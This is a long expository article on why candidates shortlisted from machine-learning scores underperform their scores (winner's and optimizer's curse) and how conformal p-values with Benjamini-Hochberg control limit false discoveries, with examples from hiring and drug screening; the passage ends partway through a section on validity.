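# Selection bias in shortlisting from machine-learning scores, and correction by false discovery rate control

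## How a shortlist is made from model scores

Employers, drug laboratories and many other organisations have more candidates than they can examine closely. A common approach is to score every candidate with a machine-learning model, examine the highest scorers and drop the rest. The shortlisted candidates tend to do worse than their scores suggested, because scores contain errors and picking the highest ones selects a disproportionate number of candidates whose scores were too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. One correction, based on the theory of multiple testing, sets the cutoff so that, on average, no more than a chosen fraction of the shortlist falls short of the requirement. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, worked out how to do this with the scores of any prediction model, and tried their method on data from hiring and drug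 discovery.

### From a pool to a shortlist

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) documents how the hiring vendor pymetrics screened applicants, using its records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to compare the game results of at least 50 people already doing that job with random profiles from its database. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. The average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. The models recommended 58.2% of applicants per position on average, and a hiring manager was unlikely to look at the others.

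The search for a new drug follows the same steps with much larger numbers. In *Machine Learning-Based Virtual Screening for the Identification of Novel CDK-9 Inhibitors*, Piazza, Poles and colleagues (2025) looked for molecules that block CDK9, a protein that helps cancer cells survive. They trained models on published measurements of how strongly known compounds inhibit CDK9, picked the best model, and used it to score 7.7 million compounds from a commercial catalogue. About 412,000 scored above 0.5, but only 93 reached 0.8. The team grouped those 93 by chemical structure to avoid buying near-duplicates, and bought 14 to test in the laboratory.

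A model trained on past cases with recorded outcomes scores a pool of candidates whose outcomes are still unknown. Someone then has to decide which candidates go on to a costly check. pymetrics used a fixed cutoff, as did Piazza and colleagues, who chose 0.8 because the model had produced no false alarms at that level on the compounds they held back to test it. Other organisations fix the number of places. On the recruitment platform that Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, the length of the shortlist depended on how many interview slots were open at the next stage. The size of the shortlist varies from pool to pool under a fixed cutoff. If the number of places is fixed, a weak pool fills them just as a strong one would, because the cutoff moves with the scores. Under either rule, the user doesn't know in advance what share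 of the shortlist will turn out to be good.

The check is the expensive step. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes a Fortune 500 firm that received about 200 applications per opening. Human recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after a first reading of the résumés, and 90% of the interviews that followed ended without a hire. That is roughly ten interviews per hire, and each one takes skilled staff away from their usual work. A better score at the résumé stage would save some of those hours, which is much of its appeal.

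Scores are noisy, and some of the noise is unrelated to the candidate. Large language models can now grade résumés directly, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) gave four such models pairs of résumés and found that all four picked the stronger one significantly more often when it came second, even though the qualifications were the same in either order.

### Counting right and wrong choices

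A *target* is a candidate whose true outcome meets the stated requirement, and a *non-target* is one whose outcome does not. The number of targets therefore depends on the requirement chosen. Of the 14 compounds that Piazza and colleagues bought, four inhibited CDK9 at concentrations below 100 micromolar, and the team judged two of them promising. (A lower concentration means a stronger compound.) The labels used to train the model were far stricter. A compound counted as active at 0.0316 micromolar or less, and as inactive from about 3.2 micromolar upwards. The strongest of the 14 measured 3.51 micromolar, so none of them was a target by the training definition.

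In hiring, the requirement is usually a stand-in for how well an applicant would do the job, which nobody has measured. Li and colleagues count an applicant as high-quality if the firm would hire that person after an interview, and Aka and colleagues use a pass in the final interview.

Once the requirement is settled, four counts describe any shortlist. In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and the shortlist has 50 people.

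| | Shortlisted | Not shortlisted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Non-targets | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of targets in the whole pool, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The *hit rate* is the share of targets on the shortlist, 30 in 50, or 60%. The *false discovery proportion* (FDP) is the share of non-targets on the shortlist:

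FDP = non-targets shortlisted ÷ total shortlisted = 20 ÷ 50 = 40%.

If the shortlist is empty, the FDP counts as zero because there are no false selections. For any non-empty shortlist, the hit rate and FDP add up to 100%.

When drawing up a shortlist, the user cannot compute its FDP, because the outcomes are still unknown. A procedure can guarantee only an average in advance. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the average FDP over repetitions of the whole procedure, with a new set of past cases and a new pool each time. If five repetitions gave FDPs of 40%, 20%, 60%, 30% and zero (the last from an empty shortlist), their average would be 30%, although only one of the five lists had an FDP of 30%. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced this definition, including the convention for the empty list.

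Under that convention, a procedure that never selects anyone has an FDR of zero, even though it finds no targets. We therefore also need a second measure, *power*, which is the average share of all targets in the pool that reach the shortlist. In the table, the shortlist included 30 of the 100 targets, and power is the average of that 30% and the corresponding percentages from the other repetitions.

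Published hit rates vary widely. In one of the experiments by Aka and colleagues, 29% of the candidates shortlisted by recruiters who saw a résumé and an automatic résumé score passed the final interview. The rate was 46% when recruiters also saw a report from an AI-led interview. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging viral genome sequences and machine learning models*, scored about 360,000 compounds for activity against the virus that causes COVID-19 and tested 346 of those predicted to be most likely to work. Of 256 compounds tested for stopping the virus from entering cells, 24 worked (9.4%). Of 128 tested against the enzyme the virus uses to copy its genetic material, 47 worked (37%).

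A hit rate of 9.4% could be excellent, depending on the base rate. In most real pools nobody knows the base rate, because nobody tests the candidates left off the shortlist. Targets can be scarce: in a fully screened set of some 41,000 molecules that Jin and Candès used to try out their method, about 3% were active against HIV. Picking at random from that set would give a hit rate of about 3%, so a shortlist with a hit rate of 9.4% would be roughly three times as good as chance, although more than nine-tenths of its molecules would be inactive.

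### What each error costs, and whom it harms

A false selection puts a non-target through the expensive check, which uses up an employer's interview hours or a laboratory's compounds and assays. Benjamini and Hochberg gave the screening of chemicals as an example: the chemist wants as many leads as possible, but too many false ones burden the confirmatory work. Jin and Candès make the same argument for hiring, and add that counting errors is reasonable provided that each one wastes about the same resources. Ten wasted first interviews meet this condition. But a simple count leaves out most of the difference between a false lead that reaches a clinical trial and one that fails a cheap assay the next morning.

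An organisation that misses a target loses what that candidate would have contributed, which matters less when there are many other targets. An employer with one vacancy and 30 qualified people on the shortlist loses little by missing the other 70. A laboratory whose library holds only three active molecules may lose the whole project by missing them. Misses are also hard to detect, because the interview or assay that would reveal a false selection is given only to shortlisted candidates.

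The two cases differ in who bears the harm. Overlooking a compound might harm patients if it would have become a drug. A qualified applicant whom the model turns down loses a chance at a job, often without any human having considered the application, and the employer has little reason to notice. The harm can accumulate when many employers use the same vendor. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% were not recommended for any of them. False selections also hurt applicants when the number of places is fixed, since an unqualified person may take an interview slot that would have gone to a qualified one.

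Controlling the FDR therefore mainly protects whoever pays for the check. Jin and Candès point out that the same mathematics can serve the applicant if the user treats "screened out" as the selection. This controls the share of qualified people among those rejected. In the table that share is only about 7% (70 of 950), even though those 70 people make up 70% of the qualified applicants. When few applicants are qualified, almost any way of rejecting people will reject mostly unqualified ones, so a low share is little reassurance to those who are qualified.

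### Each candidate as a hypothesis test

In a hypothesis test, a statistician starts from a default claim, the *null hypothesis*, and rejects it only if the data would be surprising if it were true. The *p-value*, which measures this surprise, is classically defined as the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. The statistician picks a level beforehand, often 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it.

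In shortlisting, each candidate has a separate null hypothesis, which is that the candidate is a non-target. Suppose an applicant scores 0.93, and only 2% of non-targets score that high. The p-value is then 0.02, and at the 5% level the applicant goes on the shortlist. Jin and Candès write the null hypothesis for candidate *j* as *Y*<sub>*j*</sub> ≤ *c*<sub>*j*</sub>, where *Y*<sub>*j*</sub> is the unknown outcome and *c*<sub>*j*</sub> is the threshold it has to exceed. This hypothesis is about a single candidate's outcome, which is random, whereas a textbook hypothesis is about a fixed quantity such as the average effect of a drug.

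A single test at the 5% level carries little risk of a false positive, but a thousand such tests can produce many. This is the *multiple-testing problem*. If each of the 900 non-targets in the table's pool has a 5% chance of passing, about 45 of them will pass. If 30 of the 100 targets also pass, the shortlist has about 75 candidates, and 60% of them are non-targets, even though each test was run at a 5% error level.

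A p-value of 0.05 means that 5% of non-targets would score at least as well as the candidate. It is often misread as a 5% chance that the candidate is a non-target, but that chance also depends on the share of non-targets in the pool. If targets make up a tenth of the pool, non-targets can outnumber them on the shortlist.

Researchers had tools for this long before 1995, and most aimed to limit the probability of even one false rejection, called the *familywise error rate*. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted probability by the number of tests. With 1,000 candidates and a 5% limit, an applicant would need a p-value of 0.00005 or less, and few qualified people would pass. Such a strict threshold makes sense when a single mistake would ruin the conclusion, but in screening a mistake rarely does, because the interview or the assay will catch it. Benjamini and Hochberg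 argued that the proportion of errors among the discoveries is what matters in such problems, and that accepting a modest proportion makes it possible to find many more true ones.

### Two things called selection bias

The phrase "selection bias" has two meanings in this literature, and they are easy to run together because hiring suffers from both.

A firm knows how an interview went only for the people it interviewed, so the records a model learns from cover only candidates whom somebody once selected. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms (2019)* calls this the selective labels problem, and gives the example of a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interview badly. A model trained on that firm's records would learn from a distorted sample of women, and the data would not show why.

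The other meaning of selection bias is the one behind the winner's curse. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias (2011)* explains that when a statistician has many estimates, each with its own true value, the largest few are likely to overshoot their true values substantially. This bias comes from sorting the scores and taking the top, so it can arise even when the history is complete and representative and the model is right on average.

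## Why the top-scoring candidates do worse than expected

### What sorting does to noisy scores

A simple model shows how large the winner's curse can be. Each candidate's true quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is that quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. These scores are unbiased in the usual sense that the errors average zero among candidates of any given quality.

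The shortlist is the 1% of candidates with the highest scores. Quality and error each have a variance of 1, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The top 1% of any normal distribution average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the shortlist's average score is about 3.77. Quality and error contribute to the score in the same way, so a high score is on average half quality and half error. The shortlist's average true quality is therefore only about 1.88.

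This is still a good shortlist. A random pick would average 0, and a candidate at 1.88 is better than about 97% of the pool. The result is disappointing only in comparison with the expected 3.77, which only about one candidate in 12,000 reaches.

Smaller errors narrow the gap between score and quality. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses the term *reliability* for the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality. In this model the reliability is 50%, so candidates with a given score average half that score in quality. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the reliability would be 80%, and the top 1% would average 2.98 on the score and 2.38 in quality.

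Pool size matters too, because a larger pool gives more chances for a very large error. Suppose that all the candidates are equally good, so that their scores differ only by error. The highest scorer is then simply the candidate with the largest error. For *N* candidates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the expected largest error is

*m*<sub>*N*</sub> = *N* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> φ(*x*) d*x*,

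where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at *x* and Φ is the area to its left. This is a special case of a formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). When the candidates differ in quality, some of the top score is real, and Arbuzov shows that the expected overstatement shrinks by a factor of √(1 − reliability). In the model above, that factor is about 0.71.

| Candidates in the pool | Expected largest error, all equally good | Expected overstatement of the top scorer, in the model above |
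|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 |

The inflation keeps growing with the pool, but slowly. A larger pool also contains better candidates, so it is usually still worth having.

Averaging several scores for each candidate reduces the overstatement, but less so when the scores' errors are correlated. Arbuzov considered 20 equally good AI models graded by other AI models, with scores in log-odds. A single judge overstates the winner's score by 2.09 on average. Ten judges with unrelated tastes reduce that to 0.66, but ten whose tastes have a correlation of 0.9 reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more such judges can't bring it below 0.89. Averaging the grades from the four models in *Can AI Judge You?* would not remove their shared tendency to favour the second résumé.

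### The optimizer's curse

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field, the one with the highest estimate of its value tends to win, usually because it has overestimated. Arbuzov calculates that a bidder with a perfect estimate would win only about once in 500 auctions against nine rivals, because all nine would have to underestimate.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. An employer ranking applicants is in this position. They showed that the chosen option's estimate is too high on average, even if every estimate is unbiased on its own. They call the average amount by which the option falls short of its estimate the *expected disappointment*.

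The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. The best option's estimate is right on average, so the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the best option's true value. The option with the highest estimate is chosen, and it is worth no more than the best one. It is therefore worth less than its estimate on average whenever errors can change the order of the options.

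Their first example, which EA Forum's *Optimizer’s curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest of the three averages 0.85. The whole 0.85 is disappointment. Smith and Winkler then moved the true values apart, which makes it harder for errors to change the order. The figures in their original paper were wrong because of a mistake in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction, replaced them:

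| Distance between true values (in standard deviations of the error) | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper had put the disappointment at only 0.22 for a distance of 1. The corrected numbers matter for shortlisting because candidates near the top of a pool are often close together. A second round of selection is especially prone to disappointment because the first round has removed most of the weak candidates, so errors make up more of the remaining differences in score.

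The problem is an overly optimistic estimate of what the top scorer will deliver, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out. This doesn't mean that choosing the top scorer was a mistake. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) makes the distinction precise with three quantities. The *selective winner's curse* is the gap between the winner's estimated value and its true value, and the *global winner's curse* is the gap between that estimate and the true value of the best option. *Regret* is the true value lost by not choosing the best option.

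The selective winner's curse is always the sum of the other two. In the model, when the top 1% are chosen, their scores exceed their true quality by about 1.9 on average. The best 1% by true quality would average 2.67. The chosen candidates' scores average about 1.1 above that, and their true quality averages about 0.8 below it, which is the regret. Correcting the estimates downwards removes the false expectations but leaves the regret unchanged if the ranking stays the same. Only more accurate scores would reduce the regret.

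Sorting by raw score can be a poor choice when some scores are noisier than others. In the model, a candidate who scores 3.0 has an expected quality of 1.5, while one who scores 2.5 on a test with errors half as large has an expected quality of 2.0. Sorting by score ranks the first candidate higher, although the second is the better choice.

### When picking the top causes no inflation

The scores in the model are right on average for candidates of a given quality, but someone using a shortlist needs scores that are right on average for candidates with a given *score*. This property is called *calibration*. If calibrated scores are meant as probabilities, about 60% of the candidates that score 0.6 turn out to be targets.

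When scores are calibrated, the top-scoring candidates fail, on average, no more often than their scores imply. This is because candidates with the same score succeed at a rate equal to that score, and a shortlist is made up of such groups. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any selection that uses only the score, whether the user sets a cutoff or a shortlist size. If each score equals the true probability of success given all the features the model uses, the same holds for any rule that selects on those features.

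Estimation error inflates the top scores. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two advertisements, each with a true click rate of 50%. A model estimates the two rates separately, and each estimate is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, so both are unbiased. The system shows the advertisement with the higher estimate, which is 60% three times out of four and 40% otherwise. The average estimate for the chosen advertisement is therefore 55%, although its true rate is 50%.

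Halving every score calibrates the normal model. The order stays the same, and the top 1% now average 1.88 on both the adjusted score and true quality. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's more general argument that a correct Bayesian estimate needs no further adjustment for selection, because it already takes all the data into account. The same paper describes an example by Stephen Senn, in which a laboratory measures many compounds whose true effects have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the measurement errors have a variance of 4. The best estimate of a compound's effect is then one-fifth of the measured effect, even if the laboratory picked that compound because it ranked first.

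That requires knowing how the true effects are distributed. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proves a similar result, but stresses that users must check their assumptions about this distribution. In practice, people often skip the step and rely on each estimate being unbiased. Gelman (2023), in *A chain as strong as its strongest link*, describes this habit in policy research. A randomised trial gives an unbiased estimate of a programme's effect, but if researchers mainly publish large and statistically significant estimates, the published ones are too high on average. Gelman cites work that found them too high by a factor of two or more in many cases.

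Even a calibrated score can overestimate the candidates who remain if something other than the score affects who drops out. Suppose that 60% of the applicants who score 0.6 are qualified, but the qualified ones are more likely to accept other jobs before the interviews start. Fewer than 60% of those who turn up will be qualified, although the score was right for the original pool.

Somani and colleagues measured a failure of this kind in Microsoft's advertising system, where a model estimates the probability that an advertisement is relevant to a search. The model's average calibration error was under two percentage points before other parts of the system filtered the advertisements. After filtering, it was about eight points, and the scores were mostly too high. The model had not changed, but among advertisements with similar scores, the filters had kept a disproportionate number of irrelevant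 ones.

### How an accurate model can produce a poor shortlist

Users can also expect too much of a shortlist because they misread the model's accuracy. Test reports often give *sensitivity* (the share of targets that the model picks) and *specificity* (the share of non-targets that it rejects), but neither is the hit rate, which is the share of picks that are targets.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are qualified. The model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it picks 80 of the 100 qualified applicants and 10% of the 900 unqualified ones, which is 90 people. The shortlist has 170 names, and 53% of them are unqualified. Yet the model has classified 890 of the 1,000 applicants correctly, an accuracy of 89%. (Rejecting everybody would have given 90%, which says something about how useful accuracy is here.)

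In general,

hit rate = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

The base rate has a large effect. With the same sensitivity and specificity, and 1,000 applicants each time:

| Base rate | Targets picked | Non-targets picked | Share of non-targets on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 93% |

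A developer who tests a model on equal numbers of good and bad candidates would get the results in the first row. An employer or laboratory that then uses the model on a pool with few good candidates would get results closer to those in the other two rows. This problem would arise even if the user knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly, so it is separate from the winner's curse.

A low average error over the whole pool can also hide large errors at the top. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct an extreme case in which a treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose, peaks at 1 at 98% of the maximum dose, and then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line through the origin, fitted to data spread evenly over all doses, is within about 0.03 of the true benefit for 98% of the range. But it predicts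 the highest benefit, 0.99, at the maximum dose, where the true benefit is zero. Someone who picks the dose with the highest predicted benefit therefore picks the dose with the largest prediction error.

Real models rarely fail this badly, but their very high predictions are often for unusual candidates, which were rare in the training data. The error rate for the whole pool is then a poor guide to the error rate on the shortlist. In *Model-free selective inference and applications to drug discovery*, Jin reports drug data in which a nominal error rate of 1% became more than 30% among the selected candidates.

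### Choosing and testing on the same data

A user can avoid misreading an accuracy figure by measuring the hit rate directly on past candidates whose outcomes are known. But the measured hit rate will be too high if the user also chose the model based on those candidates, because the model that did best on them did so partly by luck.

Suppose a laboratory tests 20 models with a true hit rate of 50%, each on a shortlist of 50 compounds. A hit rate measured on 50 compounds has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and the highest of 20 independent normal errors averages 1.87 standard errors. The model with the highest measured hit rate will therefore show about 63%, even though it is no better than the others. With 200 compounds per model, the figure would be about 57%.

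de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, analyse this bias for models tested on the same data. When all the models are equally good and the errors are normal, the bias in the winner's average result is proportional to one over the square root of the number of test cases. Four times as many cases halve it. The bias is smaller when one model is truly better than the rest, because luck then has less influence on which model wins. It is also smaller when the models pick many of the same compounds, since their luck is then similar.

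Trying out different cutoffs causes the same problem, often in a worse form. A strict cutoff may leave only a few test candidates, and the hit rate among so few varies a lot. If five candidates remain and the true hit rate is 50%, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five are targets. Someone who tries many models and cutoffs has a fair chance of finding such a result and will be tempted to use it. Piazza and colleagues held back compounds that were new to their model, but they then used those compounds to help set the cutoff of 0.8, so the absence of false alarms among them was no longer an unbiased estimate of how the cutoff would perform.

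The usual solution is to fix the model and the cutoff first, then measure the hit rate once on data that played no part in either choice. This works if the user counts real outcomes. It can fail if the user relies on a second model's predictions instead, as Bastani and colleagues found when they examined 55 *Management Science* papers that reported gains from data-driven decisions. In 53 of them, the gains were a model's predictions, and 35 papers used exactly the same model to make the decisions and to evaluate them.

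Bastani and colleagues tested how large the false gains could be by simulating a programme that assigns refugees to cities to help more of them find work. They built the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one. A standard evaluation still showed a gain of about 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% that earlier studies had estimated for real programmes. Training a separate model for the evaluation doesn't solve this in general, because two models of the same type tend to make the same mistakes where data are scarce.

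Assigning refugees to cities is harder than most shortlisting because nobody can observe how a person would have fared in a different city. A molecule is active or inactive whether or not anyone selects it, so a laboratory can set aside some tested molecules and count how many are active. Employers face a harder problem than laboratories because they don't know how the applicants they never interviewed would have done.

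### The Taylor-Russell tables

In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables for predicting the hit rate of a personnel selection test from the base rate, the *selection ratio* (the share of applicants the employer selects) and the test's *validity* (the correlation between test scores and later job performance). The tables assume that scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution. The hit rate is then the probability that an applicant both passes the cutoff and performs well enough, divided by the probability of passing the cutoff.

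*Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software that does the calculation, gives an example with a base rate of 50%, a selection ratio of 20% and a validity of 0.35. The hit rate is 70%, so even a modest correlation improves the shortlist considerably. Out of 1,000 applicants, the employer would select 139 who are satisfactory and 61 who are not, and would turn away 361 of the 500 satisfactory applicants.

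The results are less encouraging when good applicants are rare and the test is weak. The table below takes one line from O’Reilly's *The Taylor-Russell Tables*, for a base rate of 5% and a validity of 0.15. The last three columns follow from the same normal model and use the rule that the average performance of those selected equals the validity times their average score, if both are in standard deviations from the mean. This rule also appears in the teaching notes *Tests, Decisions and Outcomes*.

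| Share selected | Hit rate | Average score | Average true performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 1.40 | 0.21 | 1.19 |
| 10% | 8% | 1.75 | 0.26 | 1.49 |
| 5% | 9% | 2.06 | 0.31 | 1.75 |

A stricter cutoff raises the hit rate here from 7% to 9%, but it raises scores much more than performance. The top 5% of applicants score about two standard deviations above average on the test but perform only about a third of a standard deviation above average at work, and 91% of them are unsatisfactory. Because the gap between score and performance is wider than with the looser cutoff, an employer who expects performance to match the scores will be more disappointed by the stricter shortlist, even though it is better.

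The tables avoid this mistake by using the correlation between scores and real outcomes, but their accuracy depends on the numbers an employer enters. The base rate is often a guess. The employer may also overestimate the validity by trying several tests on the same staff and keeping the one with the highest correlation. If the true validity in the software guide's example were 0.25 instead of 0.35, the hit rate would be 64% instead of 70%.

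## Turning a score into a p-value with past cases

A new candidate may score high because it is good or because the model overestimated it. Past candidates with known outcomes help distinguish these cases, because some of them scored high but turned out to be non-targets. If hardly any past non-targets scored as high as the new candidate, its score is unlikely to be due to error alone.

Jin and Candès express this comparison as a p-value for each new candidate, then use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to decide how small a p-value has to be to shortlist the candidate. They named the method cfBH, but later papers usually call it *conformal selection*. It grew out of conformal prediction, which uses past cases to put a margin of error around a model's predictions.

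### Calibration data and a fixed model

The user first randomly splits past candidates with known outcomes into two groups. They then train the model on one group and hold out the other, the *calibration data*, for comparison with new candidates. The model stays fixed after training, so it scores past and new candidates by the same rule.

Comparing new candidates with the training cases instead could make the p-values too small. A flexible model can memorise its training cases, and would then give low scores to the unqualified applicants among them. Unqualified new candidates would outscore those applicants too often, because the model was not trained on them. Jin and Candès point out that the requirement also has to be independent of the calibration data. An employer should not, for example, define "qualified" as better than the median calibration case.

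Choosing between finished models can cause a similar problem. Bai and Jin (2024) tested this in *Optimized Conformal Selection* by running many models through the whole procedure and keeping the one that produced the longest shortlist. In simulations and on five sets of drug data, the FDR rose far above the level they had set. Their method, OptCS, avoids this by choosing the model with a rule that treats each new candidate and the calibration cases alike. A simpler solution is to choose the model using a third group of past cases, but that leaves fewer for training and calibration.

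### Nonconformity scores

The general method combines a model's prediction with an outcome in a single number, the *nonconformity score* *V*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the model's input data about a candidate and *y* is an outcome. The score measures how high the outcome is compared with the model's prediction. Any formula works if it is *monotone*, which means that for the same *x*, a higher *y* never gives a lower *V*.

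For a past candidate, the user puts the actual outcome into the formula. A new candidate has no outcome yet, so the user puts in the threshold *c* that the outcome has to exceed. If the result is very low compared with the values for past candidates, the threshold is below the usual outcome for such a prediction, so the new candidate's outcome will probably exceed it.

Two formulas are common. Writing *s*(*x*) for the model's score, the simpler one is outcome minus prediction:

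*V*(*x*, *y*) = *y* − *s*(*x*).

The other is the *clipped* score, which uses a very large number *M*:

*V*(*x*, *y*) = *M* − *s*(*x*) if *y* > *c*, and −*s*(*x*) if *y* ≤ *c*.

Adding *M* raises every past target's score so much that the target can never count against a new candidate. *Selection by Prediction* (Jin, 2023), a talk on the method, sets *M* to infinity.

Suppose that an employer wants people whose performance rating will be above 7, and the model predicts a 9 for a new applicant. With outcome minus prediction, the applicant's value is 7 − 9 = −2. With the clipped score it is −9. Each past applicant whose value is at or below the new applicant's counts against that applicant. Here are three past applicants, with *M* = 100:

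| Past applicant | Predicted rating | Actual rating | Outcome minus prediction | Clipped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 6 | −3.5 (counts) | −9.5 (counts) |
| B | 9.8 | 7.5 | −2.3 (counts) | 90.2 |
| C | 6 | 3 | −3 (counts) | −6 |

Applicant A counts under both formulas and is the kind of mistake the employer fears, a high prediction followed by poor performance. B met the requirement, and the model did not rate C highly. They count under the simpler formula only because the model overestimated both by more than two points. Neither counts under the clipped score, so the new applicant's p-value is smaller. Clipped-score p-values are never larger than those from outcome minus prediction, because any past non-target who scored at least as high as the new candidate counts under both.

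The clipped score requires knowing which past candidates were targets, and that isn't always possible. Jin and Candès give the example of a clinic looking for patients whose cholesterol in a month will be higher than at their first visit. If the clinic didn't record past patients' first measurements, it can't tell which of them were targets. It can still use outcome minus prediction as the score, with each new patient's own first measurement as the threshold.

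### The formula and a worked example

Let the past candidates be numbered 1 to *n*, and let *j* be a new one. The *conformal p-value* is

*p*<sub>*j*</sub> = (1 + number of past candidates *i* with *V*(*X*<sub>*i*</sub>, *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>) ≤ *V*(*X*<sub>*j*</sub>, *c*<sub>*j*</sub>)) ÷ (*n* + 1).

With the clipped score and the same threshold *c* for everyone, only past non-targets can count, and the formula becomes

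*p*<sub>*j*</sub> = (1 + number of past non-targets scoring at least as high as *j*) ÷ (*n* + 1),

or in symbols

*p*<sub>*j*</sub> = (1 + #{*i* ≤ *n* : *Y*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *c* and *s*(*X*<sub>*i*</sub>) ≥ *s*(*X*<sub>*j*</sub>)}) ÷ (*n* + 1),

where # means "the number of".

Suppose an employer has 50 new applicants and calibration data on 99 past applicants, of whom 79 were unqualified and 20 were qualified. A new applicant who scores higher than all 79 unqualified past applicants has a p-value of (1 + 0) ÷ 100 = 0.01. One who scores lower than two of the 79 and higher than the rest has a p-value of (1 + 2) ÷ 100 = 0.03, and one who scores lower than all 79 has a p-value of (1 + 79) ÷ 100 = 0.80. The 20 qualified past applicants affect the p-values only by counting toward the 100 in the denominator.

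*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) explains that the extra one in the numerator stands for the new candidate. Without it, a new candidate who beat all 79 would have a p-value of zero, as if no unqualified person could score that high. This version of the formula counts ties against the new candidate, which can only make the p-value larger. Jin and Candès also give a version that breaks ties at random.

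### Why exchangeability is enough

The formula relies on *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling past and new candidates together would not change their joint distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, informally describes this as every order being equally likely.

To see how this works, put one of the newcomers together with the 99 past applicants to make a group of 100. Rank the unqualified people in the group by score, from the highest down, and mark the top five. The newcomer is unqualified and has a p-value of 0.05 or less only if he or she is one of those five. Because of exchangeability, the newcomer is equally likely to be any of the 100 people. The chance of being one of the marked five is therefore 5 in 100. (This assumes that there are no ties and at least five unqualified people in the group. Otherwise the chance may be lower, but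 it can't be higher.)

This argument holds regardless of how the model works or how its scores are distributed. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, proves the general result that every ranking of exchangeable numbers is equally likely, whatever their distribution. Scoring each candidate with a model fixed beforehand preserves exchangeability, so the scores can come from a neural network, a simple formula or a person's hunches, as long as the same rule applies to everyone.

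This is also how the method handles scores that are too high. Some of the 79 unqualified past applicants were overrated, just as some unqualified newcomers will be. A newcomer needs to outscore nearly all 79 to get a small p-value. If the model overrates everybody by the same amount, the ranking and the p-values stay the same.

The argument for other nonconformity scores has one more step. Suppose the user knew the new candidate's true outcome and put it into the formula instead of the threshold. The new candidate's score would then be calculated the same way as the past candidates' scores, and the p-value would be at most *a* with probability at most *a*. A non-target's outcome is no higher than the threshold, so the formula has to be monotone to ensure that using the threshold cannot lower the nonconformity score, and therefore cannot lower the p-value.

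Candidates can be exchangeable without being independent. A laboratory might draw molecules at random from its library, test them, and use the results as calibration data for the rest. These draws are dependent, because the laboratory can't draw the same molecule twice, but every order is still equally likely. Jin and Candès prove that their guarantee also covers this case. Exchangeability must hold for outcomes as well as scores, however, and real records often violate it, for example when a laboratory has tested only the molecules it liked best.

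The p-values of different newcomers are also dependent, because all 50 are compared with the same 79 unqualified past applicants. If those 79 have unusually low scores, every newcomer looks better. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) use the known pattern of this dependence in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*. If the user could compute the p-values from the true outcomes, and there were no ties, the joint distribution of the p-values would depend only on the numbers of past and new candidates. A computer could then simulate it without any data on the candidates.

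### An unusual kind of validity

The argument with the 100 applicants gives a bound on the chance that two things happen together:

P(candidate *j* is a non-target and *p*<sub>*j*</sub> ≤ *a*) ≤ *a*, for every *a* between 0 and 1.

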